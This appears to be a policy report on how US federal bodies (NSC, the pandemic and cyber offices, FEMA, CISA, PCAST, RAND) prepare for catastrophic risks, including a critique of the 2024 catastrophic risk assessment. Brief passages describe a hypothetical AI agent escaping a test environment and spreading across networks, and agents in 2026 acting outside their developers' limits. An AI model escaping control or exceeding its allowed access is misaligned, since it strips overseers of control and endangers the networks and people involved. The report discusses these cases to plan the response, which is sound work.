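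During that time, the United States had a record measles outbreak, and in 2026 an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo was on course to become the largest ever. In early July 2026 the White House put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, in charge of the pandemic office. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola epidemic, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse. Former officials told NOTUS that both were well qualified but that two people were far too few.

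The White House replied that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together. This divides work that Congress had created the office to bring together. Brenner is also on loan from HHS, so she may have to settle disputes between other agencies and the department she will return to.

Long-term work has suffered more visibly than emergency work. In 2025 Trump ordered OSTP to write new rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days. More than a year later, OSTP had not released the rules. A former official blamed turnover among the NSC and OSTP staff who handle these issues. Departing staff passed the Biden playbook to the NSC, but former officials were not sure anyone was following it. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists the global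 health security coordinator position as vacant.

A President cannot abolish an office that Congress created, as Lawrence Gostin, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained in a CNN report on KVIA. But the President can achieve nearly the same result by declining to staff or fund it. The law still helped when the White House wanted a pandemic office again in 2026. The White House only had to appoint a director, who had a legal mandate and a seat on the NSC from the first day.

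### The National Cyber Director

Congress had already created a similar office for cybersecurity in January 2021, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President and coordinates the agencies' work on protecting computer networks. Unlike the pandemic director, the cyber director needs Senate confirmation, and the law allows a much larger staff, of up to 75 people.

The office overlapped with the NSC from the beginning. Before the first director, Chris Inglis, arrived in July 2021, Biden had put a deputy national security adviser, Anne Neuberger, in charge of cybersecurity at the NSC. Broadly, her staff dealt with foreign hackers and the government's own cyber operations, while Inglis's office worked on domestic defenses, long-term strategy and agencies' budgets. Real attacks involve both sets of duties. If Russian hackers shut down an American pipeline, one team wants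 to respond to Russia while the other wants to get the fuel moving, and the companies involved may hear from both.

Under Trump, the cyber director's office has competed with other parts of the White House. His memorandum does not list the director as a member or regular attendee of the NSC, and according to Curlee, Miller's council took up cyber policy. The office still produced a seven-page national strategy in March 2026 and helped with the executive order on AI in June. The director, Sean Cairncross, left in November. Matishak reports in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (2026) that Miller had pushed for his removal, arguing that he lacked the credentials.

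Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting national cyber director and a few days later decided to nominate her for the permanent job. A nominee cannot also be the acting director, so she became an adviser to the office and Jay Clayton took over temporarily, according to *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* (Starks, 2026). Clayton was already Director of National Intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

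This arrangement makes some sense because AI agents are now a major source of cyberattacks and one person can act on both problems at once. A former official told Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, that it could concentrate more authority in the White House. A senior administration official responded that Clayton would stay only until the Senate confirmed Davies. Confirmation could take a while because Democrats will control the Senate from January. Until then, the official who is supposed to give the President impartial intelligence about cyber threats also runs the policy for dealing with them.

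The pandemic director has a guaranteed seat on the NSC but almost no staff. The cyber director attends NSC meetings only by invitation but has more staff, although news reports suggest that the office has shrunk.

### Choosing a home for a risk

A government that wants someone in the White House to watch over a catastrophic risk can add a directorate to the NSC, create an office by statute or form a separate committee. A directorate usually has the best access to the President, because it works for an adviser who sees him constantly. It loses that advantage if the adviser is busy elsewhere, as one who is also Secretary of State often is. A committee's access depends on its chair. The Super Intelligence Force has access because it reports to the President and his chief of staff, while the officials DHS gathers for its catastrophic risk assessment have very little.

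The NSC also handles secrets well, which helps if intelligence agencies suspect that someone released a virus on purpose. In a natural outbreak, the same secrecy can hinder the response. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the White House had ordered HHS to treat its top-level coronavirus meetings as classified, which kept out experts without security clearances. The NSC's spokesman denied that the council had been secretive. A statutory office that does most of its work in the open, with a few cleared staff for intelligence matters, would suit pandemics better. Work on nuclear terrorism belongs inside the NSC because nearly everything worth discussing is secret.

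A statute gives a pandemic office some protection against being closed or left idle, which an NSC directorate almost entirely lacks. Bolton needed only the President's permission to merge the pandemic team. Lawmakers could strengthen the statutory office by setting a minimum staff, or by requiring the President to explain to Congress in writing why the director's post has been empty for more than a few months. The President could still ignore the office's advice, but either measure would make it harder to let the office stop functioning without anyone noticing.

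Congress has little control over the NSC's staff. The Senate does not confirm the national security adviser, NSC staff rarely testify, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to the council. Senate confirmation lets lawmakers question a director and obtain promises, but it also produces vacancies and acting officials, as happened recently at the cyber office. For pandemics, where a six-month vacancy could be very harmful, Congress was probably right to let the President appoint the director alone, and would do better to require regular testimony than confirmation.

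These designs can work together. Under Biden, the statutory office wrote plans while the NSC directorate followed foreign outbreaks and intelligence. This arrangement needs a rule for which office leads when an outbreak reaches the United States, or the two will compete as the cyber teams did. A committee of departments could share information under them, but it would be poorly suited to leading a fast response because its members have other jobs and other bosses.

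Whatever the design, White House staff should not run operations themselves. In 1985 and 1986, members of the NSC staff secretly helped sell weapons to Iran and used some of the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had restricted military aid to them. The Tower Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, recommended in 1987 that the staff coordinate policy and leave its execution to the departments, and that the NSC have a legal adviser. Reagan accepted all of the recommendations. People who disagree about much else still accept that the staff should leave execution to the departments. Bolton calls the affair the NSC's worst mistake, and the Heritage Foundation's *Memo to a New President* concludes that involving the staff in independent operations "is a bad idea".

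The commission advised against writing these rules into law and trusted future advisers to respect them. Two former defense secretaries complained that Obama's staff contacted military commanders directly. In 2025 the White House merged the legal adviser's job into the Counsel's Office, and Curlee reports that the NSC's counterterrorism director was overseeing lethal operations.

If hospitals are running out of masks in a pandemic, the White House pandemic office should find out why the masks are late, get the agencies to agree on who needs them most, and take any dispute to the President. HHS and FEMA should buy and deliver the masks, under purchasing rules that auditors can check. A well-meaning White House official might be tempted to step in, since a call to a manufacturer can have a shipment moving by evening. But that official may not know what HHS has already ordered, has no authority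 to sign a contract, and could favor a governor who happens to have the official's phone number.

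## Working with FEMA and the emergency response system

HHS and FEMA deliver masks in a pandemic through a response system built mainly for storms, floods and fires. Emergency managers describe it as "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported". A mayor who needs help asks the governor, the governor asks the President, and FEMA coordinates what the federal agencies send. The system works well when a hurricane hits two states and the others can help. But a pandemic can hit every state at once, and a cyberattack may not meet the legal definition of a disaster.

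### What the President can declare

The Stafford Act lets the President declare either an emergency or a major disaster. An emergency is "any occasion or instance" in which the President decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or public health and safety, or avert a catastrophe. A major disaster must be either a natural catastrophe, such as a hurricane or earthquake, or a fire, flood or explosion "regardless of cause".

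An emergency declaration mostly funds urgent protective work, and the President must report to Congress if the cost passes $5 million. A major disaster declaration can also fund the rebuilding of public facilities and a wider range of help for families. A governor normally has to request either one. The President can declare an emergency without a request when the federal government has the main responsibility, as President Clinton did after the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City.

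The legal definitions of an emergency and a major disaster used to be looser. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) shows that under a 1974 law, both included any "other catastrophe". President Carter declared emergencies over toxic waste at Love Canal, New York, in 1978 and over the arrival of Cuban refugees in Florida in 1980. Congress's auditors complained that the law did not make clear whether it covered such events. In 1988 Congress broadened the definition of an emergency and narrowed that of a major disaster.

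A broad definition of an emergency does not guarantee federal help. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush refused Alaska's request for a declaration over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. He could have declared an emergency, because the new definition did not exclude events caused by people. The mayor of Valdez nevertheless told a House subcommittee that the spill did not qualify because people had caused it.

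Most of the catastrophic threats that Congress listed in 2022 could count as major disasters. The definition covers natural catastrophes, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption, and explosions, such as a nuclear detonation. COVID-19 counted as a natural catastrophe, but a virus that someone had engineered and released might not. The President could declare an emergency while lawyers debated whether such a release was a major disaster. Harm caused by an AI system would not clearly fit the definition unless it involved a fire, flood or explosion.

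### From civil defense to FEMA

The law that created the NSC in 1947 also created the National Security Resources Board, which advised the President on mobilizing industry and civilians for war. The board soon took on planning for civil defense, the protection of civilians from attack. Disaster relief developed separately. Congress had paid for relief case by case since the early 1800s, and in 1950 gave the President standing authority to send federal help.

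Presidents then repeatedly combined and separated disaster relief and civil defense. In 1953 President Truman gave disaster relief to the Federal Civil Defense Administration, which mainly prepared for nuclear attack. President Kennedy moved civil defense to the Pentagon in 1961 and left relief with a White House office. President Nixon closed that office in 1973 and divided its work between the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the General Services Administration. In 1977 the governors, tired of dealing with so many agencies, asked for a single office. President Carter created FEMA in 1979 and gave it both duties.

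FEMA was independent until 2003, when it became part of DHS and lost some of its responsibilities. After the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress returned many of them and made FEMA a distinct agency within the department.

There is a good case for having one organization respond to both enemy attacks and natural disasters, because survivors of either need food, shelter and medical care. But leaders can then move staff away from other work to the threat that worries them most. In 2025, for example, DHS temporarily assigned FEMA employees to help hire immigration officers.

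### Plans, functions and a lead agency

The National Response Framework is the government's basic guide to disaster response. FEMA led the writing of its first edition in 2008, and the framework applies whether or not the President has declared an emergency or major disaster. It groups federal help into 15 emergency support functions, each with a coordinating agency. HHS coordinates public health and medical services, the Energy Department coordinates energy, and FEMA handles information and planning. If a blackout leaves a hospital short of fuel and nurses, the request goes to the people responsible for each, and they work from the same information about the incident.

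FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) explains how agencies carry out the framework. It has annexes for five kinds of incident: food and agriculture, biological, power outage, nuclear and radiological, and oil and chemical, but none for cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. In 2022, Congress required an annex on catastrophic incidents, which would add a strategy for when several kinds of infrastructure fail together.

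FEMA coordinates the federal response when the President makes a Stafford Act declaration. Without one, a 2003 presidential directive requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate federal resources if any of these conditions applies:

- Another federal agency, acting under its own authority, asks for the Secretary's help.
- State and local authorities are overwhelmed and ask for federal help.
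- More than one federal agency becomes substantially involved.
- The President tells the Secretary to take charge.

Almost any catastrophic incident would meet the third condition within hours. But the Secretary's duty to coordinate does not determine which agency leads. Sometimes a law names the lead agency. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Coast Guard, for example, take command of oil and chemical spills. In other cases, under a directive that President Obama issued in 2016, the agencies can agree on a leader or the President can name one. FEMA expects authority to be unclear in "novel, complex, or large-scale incidents", a category that includes most catastrophic risks.

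The lead agency appoints a senior official, decides which other agencies need to take part, sets priorities and speaks to the public, but it cannot take over other agencies' legal powers. It can use FEMA's planners and operations center, and usually reimburses FEMA for them. In 2021, for instance, HHS reimbursed FEMA for staff who helped HHS shelter migrant children.

This gives a lead agency with a tight budget a reason to delay asking for help. FEMA can also reduce its support if it needs the same people for declared disasters. A declaration avoids much of this problem, because FEMA can then pay other agencies from its Disaster Relief Fund.

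### Incidents without a declaration

FEMA deployed 11 times in 2022 and 2023 to incidents without a Stafford Act declaration. The Congressional Research Service examined a selection of such cases, going back to a deadly heat wave in 1980. These cases show that a written plan is of little use if responders do not know about it.

In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax, which sickened 22 people, five of whom died. The federal plan put the FBI in charge of responding to the crime and FEMA in charge of managing its consequences. But responders on Capitol Hill did not follow the plan, and most did not know it could help them. The Capitol Police managed the first few days without a formal command structure, and their board then hired an outside consultant as incident commander. When Senator Barbara Mikulski asked who was in charge of the decontamination, the head of the EPA said the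 White House homeland security office led the overall effort and local coordinators led the work on site.

Responders to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill had two conflicting plans. The National Response Framework has federal agencies support state and local governments, while the oil spill plan puts federal officials in charge. Admiral Thad Allen, who led the federal response, warned afterwards that the government had to reconcile the two before another disaster. The same conflict could arise after a nuclear attack or a dangerous AI incident, because states would run the emergency services while federal agencies would have most of the relevant expertise.

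Preparation for the year 2000 went better. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read "00" as 1900. President Clinton set up a council almost two years ahead, and FEMA led its group on emergency services. The group planned for many systems failing in different places at once, and FEMA prepared a supplement to the federal response plan. Few serious failures occurred, mainly because companies and agencies had fixed their software, so nobody learned how well the emergency plan would have worked. The planners also knew the fault and the date in advance, which is unlikely with AI or a new disease.

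During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, health agencies led the response and FEMA supported them. FEMA helped set up screening at five airports and led planning for an outbreak in Mexico or Central America that might cross the border. This arrangement let doctors make the medical decisions while emergency managers handled planning and coordination. But only four people were diagnosed with Ebola in the United States, and the same division of work proved much harder during COVID-19.

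### Crimson Contagion and the change of lead in 2020

From January to August 2019, HHS ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion with other federal agencies, 12 states, and many hospitals and companies. In the scenario, tourists brought a new strain of influenza home from China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. Forecasters in the exercise expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

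HHS's draft report that October described confusion about which duties belonged to HHS and which to FEMA and the rest of DHS. HHS was supposed to lead but did not have clear authority or enough money. States did not know where to send some requests for supplies, and American factories could not make enough protective equipment.

The same problems appeared within months, while HHS was leading the early response to COVID-19. On March 13, President Trump declared a nationwide emergency, the first time a President had done so without requests from governors. On March 19, the White House coronavirus task force put FEMA in charge of the federal operation, and HHS continued to provide the medical expertise. The New York Times published the findings from Crimson Contagion the same day.

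FEMA was better equipped for the operational work. It had a national coordination center, ten regional offices that already worked with the states, and a disaster fund with tens of billions of dollars. But it was used to moving supplies from places with plenty to places with none, and in March 2020 almost everyone was short. Governors bid against one another, and sometimes against the federal government, for masks and ventilators. FEMA arranged flights to bring supplies from Asia faster, but the flights could not make up for the worldwide shortage.

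Moving the operation to FEMA was probably right, but officials had to learn new procedures and reporting lines while hospitals were filling up. HHS and FEMA had seven months after the exercise to agree on when FEMA would take over operations and which decisions HHS would keep. With an agreement, states would have known whom to ask for masks, although it would not by itself have increased the supply.

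Trump later approved major disaster declarations for all 50 states, the first such declarations for an infectious disease. According to the Congressional Research Service, the scale and duration of the work required an unprecedented use of FEMA's resources, while the agency was also responding to hurricanes and other storms.

### Two AI incidents

The emergency response system would treat two hypothetical AI incidents very differently. In the first, hackers use AI agents to break into the control systems of electric utilities and black out several states in January. In the second, an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment and copies itself across business and government networks, using their computing power but not damaging any equipment.

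| | Regional blackout | Spreading AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Major disaster declaration | Not for the outage alone, but possible for resulting fires or explosions | Almost certainly not |
| Emergency declaration | Very likely | Possible, but of limited use |
| DHS duty to coordinate | Begins when overwhelmed states ask for help or several agencies become involved | Begins when several agencies become involved |
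| Main plans | Power outage annex and national cyber plan | National cyber plan |
| Likely lead | FEMA for helping the public | Unclear without a presidential decision |

In the blackout, governors would quickly ask for help, and the President could declare an emergency, as President George W. Bush did for New York and other states after the blackout of August 2003. FEMA would coordinate generators, shelter and water. The Energy Department would work with the utilities, and under a 2015 law its Secretary could also give them emergency orders if the President declared a grid security emergency. The President might therefore make two declarations on the same day under different laws.

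FEMA tells agencies to treat suspected terrorism as terrorism until the Attorney General decides otherwise. The FBI would want to preserve the infected computers as evidence, while the utilities would want to wipe them and restore power. To address this conflict, the operational plan lets the Attorney General place a senior law enforcement official in the group coordinating the response.

The use of AI would make little difference to the first day's relief work, since people without heat need the same help whatever caused the outage. It would matter more for preventing a second attack, because the AI developer might have records of what the agents had done and might be able to shut off the hackers' access. But none of the emergency support functions is designed for AI companies. The closest is the one that coordinates with businesses and infrastructure operators, and its staff would need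 to know whom to call at each developer.

The system would have more trouble handling the spreading agent because there would be no damaged place for FEMA to help. A governor would have little reason to request an emergency declaration while hospitals and power plants were still working. The President could argue that he was averting a catastrophe, but FEMA supplies such as water and cots would not stop a computer program.

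CISA, the cybersecurity agency in DHS, has more suitable powers, but they are limited. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 Center for a New American Security study by Egan, Michaels and Withers, cites a 2024 order that gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect a vulnerable networking product. CISA cannot issue such orders to most private companies or for military and intelligence systems, over which the National Security Agency has similar powers.

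A 2016 directive on cyber incidents gave the FBI the lead in investigating attackers and DHS the lead in helping victims. With a spreading agent, there might be no human attacker to investigate. In 2021, Congress created a cyber response fund, which the Secretary of Homeland Security can use after declaring a "significant incident". It is the nearest equivalent to disaster aid for computer networks, but Congress provided only $20 million a year for five years.

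In 2025 the administration directed agencies to revise CISA's incident playbooks to cover AI. Egan and colleagues argued that the revision needed a clear definition of an AI incident that distinguished between attacks on AI systems, attacks using AI, and failures of the systems themselves. The federal guidance of October 2026 partly meets that need by defining a control incident. It sets out what developers should do but does not designate a lead agency.

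In June 2024, CISA had already held a tabletop exercise, a discussion of a simulated incident, with the FBI, the NSA, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. A second followed in September, and the two helped CISA write a guide to sharing information. An exercise on a spreading agent should also include FEMA. If the agent reached a hospital network or a water plant, the incident would become a physical emergency, and the lead agency might have to change midway, as it did in 2020.

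A new incident annex could settle this in advance. CISA could lead while the harm stayed within computer networks. Once lives were at risk, FEMA could take over assistance to the public, with CISA still in charge of the technical work. The President could change the arrangement if it did not suit the incident.

### Moving duties to the states

Trump has suggested dissolving FEMA in its current form and wants states to take on more of its work. In January 2025 he created the FEMA Review Council, led by the secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense. The council approved its final report in May 2026. According to CBS News, an earlier draft called for cutting FEMA's workforce by half, but the final recommendations seemed to drop that proposal.

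The council proposed raising the amount of damage a state must suffer before it qualifies for help with rebuilding. States that qualified would get a lump sum up front instead of waiting for FEMA to reimburse them project by project. The Congressional Research Service notes that auditors and FEMA had already found the existing threshold too low. It also notes that some earlier payments based on large advance estimates had led to delays and cost overruns.

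Members of the FEMA Review Council wanted FEMA to concentrate on national standards, faster funding and coordinating federal resources in catastrophes, according to the National League of Cities' *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026). NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026) also lists standards for catastrophic planning and exercises among the recommendations. A good argument for this focus is that FEMA could prepare better for a disaster that no state could handle if it had fewer small floods to manage. When the 2025 hurricane season began, it had 710 open declarations and only 12 percent of its incident management staff available for new disasters.

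E&E News' *Internal report urges Trump to transform disaster aid* describes a plan that would base FEMA's payments on measurements such as wind speed or flood depth. Pandemics and cyberattacks have no such simple measure, so FEMA would need another formula for them or would have to keep paying actual costs.

At least half of the FEMA council's recommendations need action by Congress (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response*, 2026). The main bill, the Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act, would take FEMA out of DHS (Recamara, *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog*, 2026). A House committee approved it in September 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by July 2026 (Davidson, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*, 2026). Other proposals range from expanding FEMA's aid programs to abolishing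 the agency and giving states the money as block grants.

An independent FEMA would no longer compete with immigration enforcement for a secretary's attention. But CISA would presumably stay in DHS, so responding to a cyberattack that caused a blackout would require close cooperation between two separate organizations. The President would also have to revise the 2003 directive, which makes the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for coordination.

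FEMA's staff fell 22 percent between January 2025 and June 2026, to 20,300 (Frank, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*, 2026). In August, the Senate confirmed Cameron Hamilton as the agency's first permanent administrator of Trump's second term. In November, he told a House panel that he wanted significant changes but gave no details (News From The States, *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes*, 2026).

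Many states are not ready to take over. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (2026) reports that 1,191 of 8,612 full-time state emergency management positions were vacant in fiscal year 2025, and that 16 states had layoffs or hiring freezes. Some state agencies relied on federal money for nearly their whole budget. According to NEMA (2026), the association of state emergency managers, Mississippi has begun to build its own aid programs for families and public facilities, but that takes time and money.

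States make up for some of these shortages by helping one another. After winter storms in early 2026, Massachusetts and Rhode Island received 306 people from five other states to clear snow. That worked because those five states could spare them. Every state would need its own nurses in a severe pandemic and its own computer specialists in a nationwide cyberattack.

States everywhere would also run short of money. Most must balance their operating budgets, usually every year or two, so falling tax revenue would force them to cut spending or draw on reserves just as their costs rose. The federal government can borrow, and it can buy supplies for the whole country, which would prevent the bidding between governors that drove up prices in 2020.

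States could reasonably handle more of the ordinary floods and storms if they had time to prepare. The federal government would still need stockpiles, trained staff and the ability to buy supplies quickly for disasters that hit every state. FEMA would have to keep more staff than its reduced everyday workload seemed to justify, and give them regular exercises to replace the experience they now get from smaller disasters.

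## Scientific advice and risk assessment

FEMA's planners need to know roughly how likely a catastrophe is, how much warning they would get and what damage to expect. They can draw on experience for hurricanes, but for an asteroid or an engineered virus they depend on scientists, most of whom work in other agencies or outside the government.

### How advice reaches officials

OSTP is closest to the President, and its director can take a finding directly to him or to the budget office. The officials on its National Science and Technology Council can discuss classified material and promise their agencies' help. But they answer to departments that may look bad in an honest assessment, so they are not the best people to write one.

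PCAST's members come from universities and companies and serve part-time. President Trump re-established the council in January 2025 with up to 24 members and made his science adviser a co-chair. Usually a few members interview experts and draft a report, which the whole council debates and approves.

PCAST can work quickly. In the summer of 2009, President Obama asked it to review preparations for the swine flu pandemic, and it reported in August, before the autumn wave. It urged the government to speed up the first vaccine deliveries and to put one White House official in charge. It also described a plausible scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. Many news reports treated this as a forecast, though the council had not offered it as one. The CDC later estimated that about 12,500 Americans had died.

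Because PCAST's members come from outside the government, the Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to it. The Act requires a charter, which normally expires after two years unless the government renews it. It also requires a membership that fairly balances different points of view. The committee must announce its meetings in advance, admit the public and keep minutes, and a federal official must attend. It can close a meeting to discuss classified information or trade secrets. Small groups that only prepare material for the full committee can also meet in private, so the public often sees the final debate but not the drafting. These rules will apply to the AI report that the Super Intelligence Force requested from PCAST, and much of the report's evidence is secret or the property of AI companies.

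The National Academies, a private institution that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government, have their own rules. They must publish the names of proposed committee members for comment and open their evidence-gathering sessions to the public, but committees can deliberate in private. Outside experts review each draft report. A study often takes more than a year, so the process suits long-term problems, such as weaknesses in the electric grid, better than emergencies, such as the outbreak of a new virus.

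Agencies can also hire a research center. RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024) explains that the Homeland Security Act lets DHS set up federally funded centers for independent analysis. Researchers at this center, which RAND runs, can work full-time on a problem and handle classified material. They don't have to hold public meetings or balance their membership. However, the agency decides what they study and can ignore their findings. DHS used this approach for the assessment Congress required in 2022.

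### The assessment of six threats

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed the unclassified research on six threats, from AI to supervolcanoes. They did not run new models or interview intelligence officials. For each threat they traced how a catastrophe could come about and judged four kinds of harm:

- deaths, to the nearest order of magnitude
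- damage to ecosystems
- breakdown of economies and governments
- loss of human capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings

Counting only deaths would have missed some catastrophes, such as a collapse of government across several continents, which might kill relatively few people at first but still set civilization back for decades.

| Threat | Likelihood | Trend over the next decade |
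|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 30 meters wide: about every 100 years. 300 meters: every 100,000 years. 3 kilometers: every 10 million years | Constant or decreasing |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Constant |
| Climate change | Less than 1 percent for warming above 4°C | Increasing |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 percent | Increasing |
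| Pandemic | No overall figure, but natural pandemics will become more frequent | Increasing |
| AI | No figure | Increasing, by an unknown amount |

The figures for asteroids and volcanoes come from physical evidence such as craters, ash deposits and telescope observations, so they can be compared directly. Over the 30 years that Congress asked about, the chance of a supereruption is about 1 in 500, and the chance of a 3-kilometer asteroid impact is about 3 in a million. The eruption is several hundred times more likely, yet the United States has an office for asteroids, while Willis and colleagues found no organized international effort to watch for supereruptions.

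The assessment does not rank all six threats by probability. No AI catastrophe has occurred, and nuclear war depends on decisions that leaders have not yet made. Listing six percentages together would have hidden the difference between a rate measured from the geological record and a guess. But Congress had asked for estimates of cumulative risk, and officials who must divide a budget still have to compare the threats. For pandemics, a wide range with a clear warning, like the one given for nuclear war, would have been more useful to them than no number.

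Willis and colleagues instead sort the threats by the quality of the evidence and how far the damage would spread. Where the evidence is good and the damage regional, as with a small asteroid or the ashfall near a volcano, they recommend that FEMA and DHS begin planning with their existing methods. Pandemics and very large eruptions also require agreements with other countries. For AI, engineered diseases and extreme climate change, they recommend that planners test each strategy against many scenarios and choose one that works tolerably in most, even if it is the best in none. A stockpile of food, for example, would help after an eruption, a nuclear war or a long blackout. Willis and colleagues also call for a federal research program on all these risks.

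This is sensible advice, but an official could agree with the whole assessment without having to act on it. The recommendations do not include deadlines, costs or a lead agency, and according to the cover pages, the findings do not necessarily reflect DHS's opinion.

Willis and colleagues also state some judgments differently in different places. The summary says that ecological damage from a nuclear war "could result in human extinction", but the nuclear chapter concludes that this is unlikely with existing or foreseeable arsenals. The text calls the trend in AI risk uncertain, but a table lists it as increasing. They also use "epistemic" for uncertainty that research cannot remove and "aleatory" for the kind it can, roughly the reverse of the usual meanings. None of this undermines the main findings, but someone who reads only the summary would come away more worried about nuclear extinction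 than the evidence warrants.

Pielke thought the assessment by Willis and colleagues was well done and stressed that it does not identify climate change as an existential risk. One test in the climate chapter defines a health catastrophe as the death of a quarter of the population, about 2 billion people worldwide. No published study suggests that climate change could kill that many people in a single event. Pielke is right about extinction, but Willis and colleagues still include severe warming among the global risks and say that warming of more than 4°C could have catastrophic results, so the assessment is less reassuring than his summary suggests.

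### The AI chapter after two years

The AI chapter reflects the view from 2024, and partly from 2023, because its literature search ended in September 2023. Willis and colleagues described existing AI systems as narrow, each working in a single domain. They saw AI mainly as something that could worsen other dangers, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen or by giving a general a false warning of a nuclear attack. They found no compelling evidence that AI could take power from humanity within 30 years and called such scenarios "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

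Much of this is now out of date. The agents that hacked Hugging Face and filed visa applications in 2026 operated in more than one domain and acted outside the limits their developers had set. The harm was small, and the incidents do not prove that AI could overthrow a government. But researchers who study loss of control now have real cases as well as thought experiments.

The judgment that response and recovery were "not applicable" to AI was doubtful even when RAND published it. Four months earlier, CISA had held an exercise with OpenAI and Microsoft on responding to an AI incident. Planners can decide who calls the developer, who disconnects infected networks and who keeps a hospital running without them, even though nobody can write a recovery plan for every possible AI catastrophe.

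The argument that AI amplifies other risks has held up better. Willis and colleagues also noted that a would-be attacker needs laboratory skill and equipment as well as information, which remains a good reason to control access to both.

RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* lists a September 2026 paper on American strategy for superintelligence, which starts from the premise that a growing number of experts think superintelligence is possible. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, suggest concentrating on promising measures that do not require the federal government, and see near-term value in disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three competing views of where AI is heading and argues that policymakers must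 act before anyone knows which is right.

Congress does not require another assessment until 2033. That interval is reasonable for volcanoes, because their eruption rate will not change in a decade, but it is far too long for AI. DHS could ask RAND to revise only the AI and pandemic chapters every year or two.

### The national risk register

In March 2025 President Trump ordered a different kind of assessment, a National Risk Register. According to MeriTalk's *Trump National Resilience Strategy Pushing Risk Management to States*, the register was to identify, describe and measure risks to critical infrastructure and related systems. The order, the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), gave the national security adviser 240 days, until mid-November 2025, to produce it with the budget director and agency heads. The order also names space weather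 among the dangers that state and local investment should address.

There is no public sign that the White House has finished the register. The adviser responsible, Mike Waltz, left in the NSC staff cuts six weeks after Trump signed the order. Officials may have completed a classified version, which could still guide the federal budget, but a governor or a power company could not use it to decide what to protect.

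The register would have filled a gap left by the RAND assessment, which deals with threats to civilization and mostly avoids numbers. The register has to measure risks and covers the more ordinary ones that could disable a port or a power grid. DHS had tried something similar in 2016, when its policy office asked RAND to identify the greatest risks to homeland security and help it set priorities. RAND (2018) published the method with a set of summary sheets. Britain, by contrast, has published a national register since 2008 and revises it regularly.

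The order also aimed to replace the "all-hazards" approach to infrastructure with a "risk-informed" one, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). An all-hazards planner prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as a loss of power, while a risk-informed planner spends more on the most likely or most damaging events. The risk-informed approach can save money, but only if the planner has estimates of how likely and how damaging each event is. Agencies have been told to prioritize by risk, but without the register they have not been given a ranking to use.

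### NASA, FEMA and asteroids

American scientists and emergency planners work together more closely on asteroids than on any other catastrophic risk. NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. The office pays for telescope surveys, has specialists calculate whether an object might hit the Earth, and warns the rest of the government. A FEMA employee works there as a liaison. A working group of the National Science and Technology Council coordinates the other agencies. In 2023 it published a national strategy whose goals include regular exercises and better cooperation between departments.

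NASA also tested a defense in September 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no danger. The crash shortened the time Dimorphos takes to orbit a larger asteroid by about half an hour. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of nearby asteroids at least 140 meters wide by 2020, but astronomers have still found fewer than half. NASA plans to launch a space telescope in late 2027 to search for the rest.

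NASA and FEMA have held joint asteroid impact exercises since 2013. The fourth, in 2022, gave participants only six months' warning and concentrated on coordination between federal and state governments, according to NASA. It exposed 11 gaps. By the next exercise, NASA had trained more people to model impact damage but still lacked good radar for small, fast asteroids. Few interagency bodies check so openly whether they have fixed the problems from their last exercise.

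NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024) describes the fifth exercise, held in April 2024 with about 95 participants, including officials from the State Department, Space Command and foreign space agencies. In the scenario, an asteroid had a 72 percent chance of hitting the Earth in July 2038. It was probably 100 to 320 meters wide, but could have been as small as 60 meters or as large as 800. The possible impact points stretched from the South Pacific across North America to Saudi Arabia, and an impact could affect between zero and 20 million people. Telescopes would not be able to see the asteroid for another seven months because it had moved too close to the Sun.

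The participants worked out three options for senior officials:

- wait for the new telescope observations
- start work at once on a spacecraft to fly past the asteroid, for $200 million to $400 million
- start work on a spacecraft that would stay with the asteroid and measure it in detail, for $800 million to $1 billion, and decide later whether to equip it to push the asteroid off course for another $200 million to $300 million

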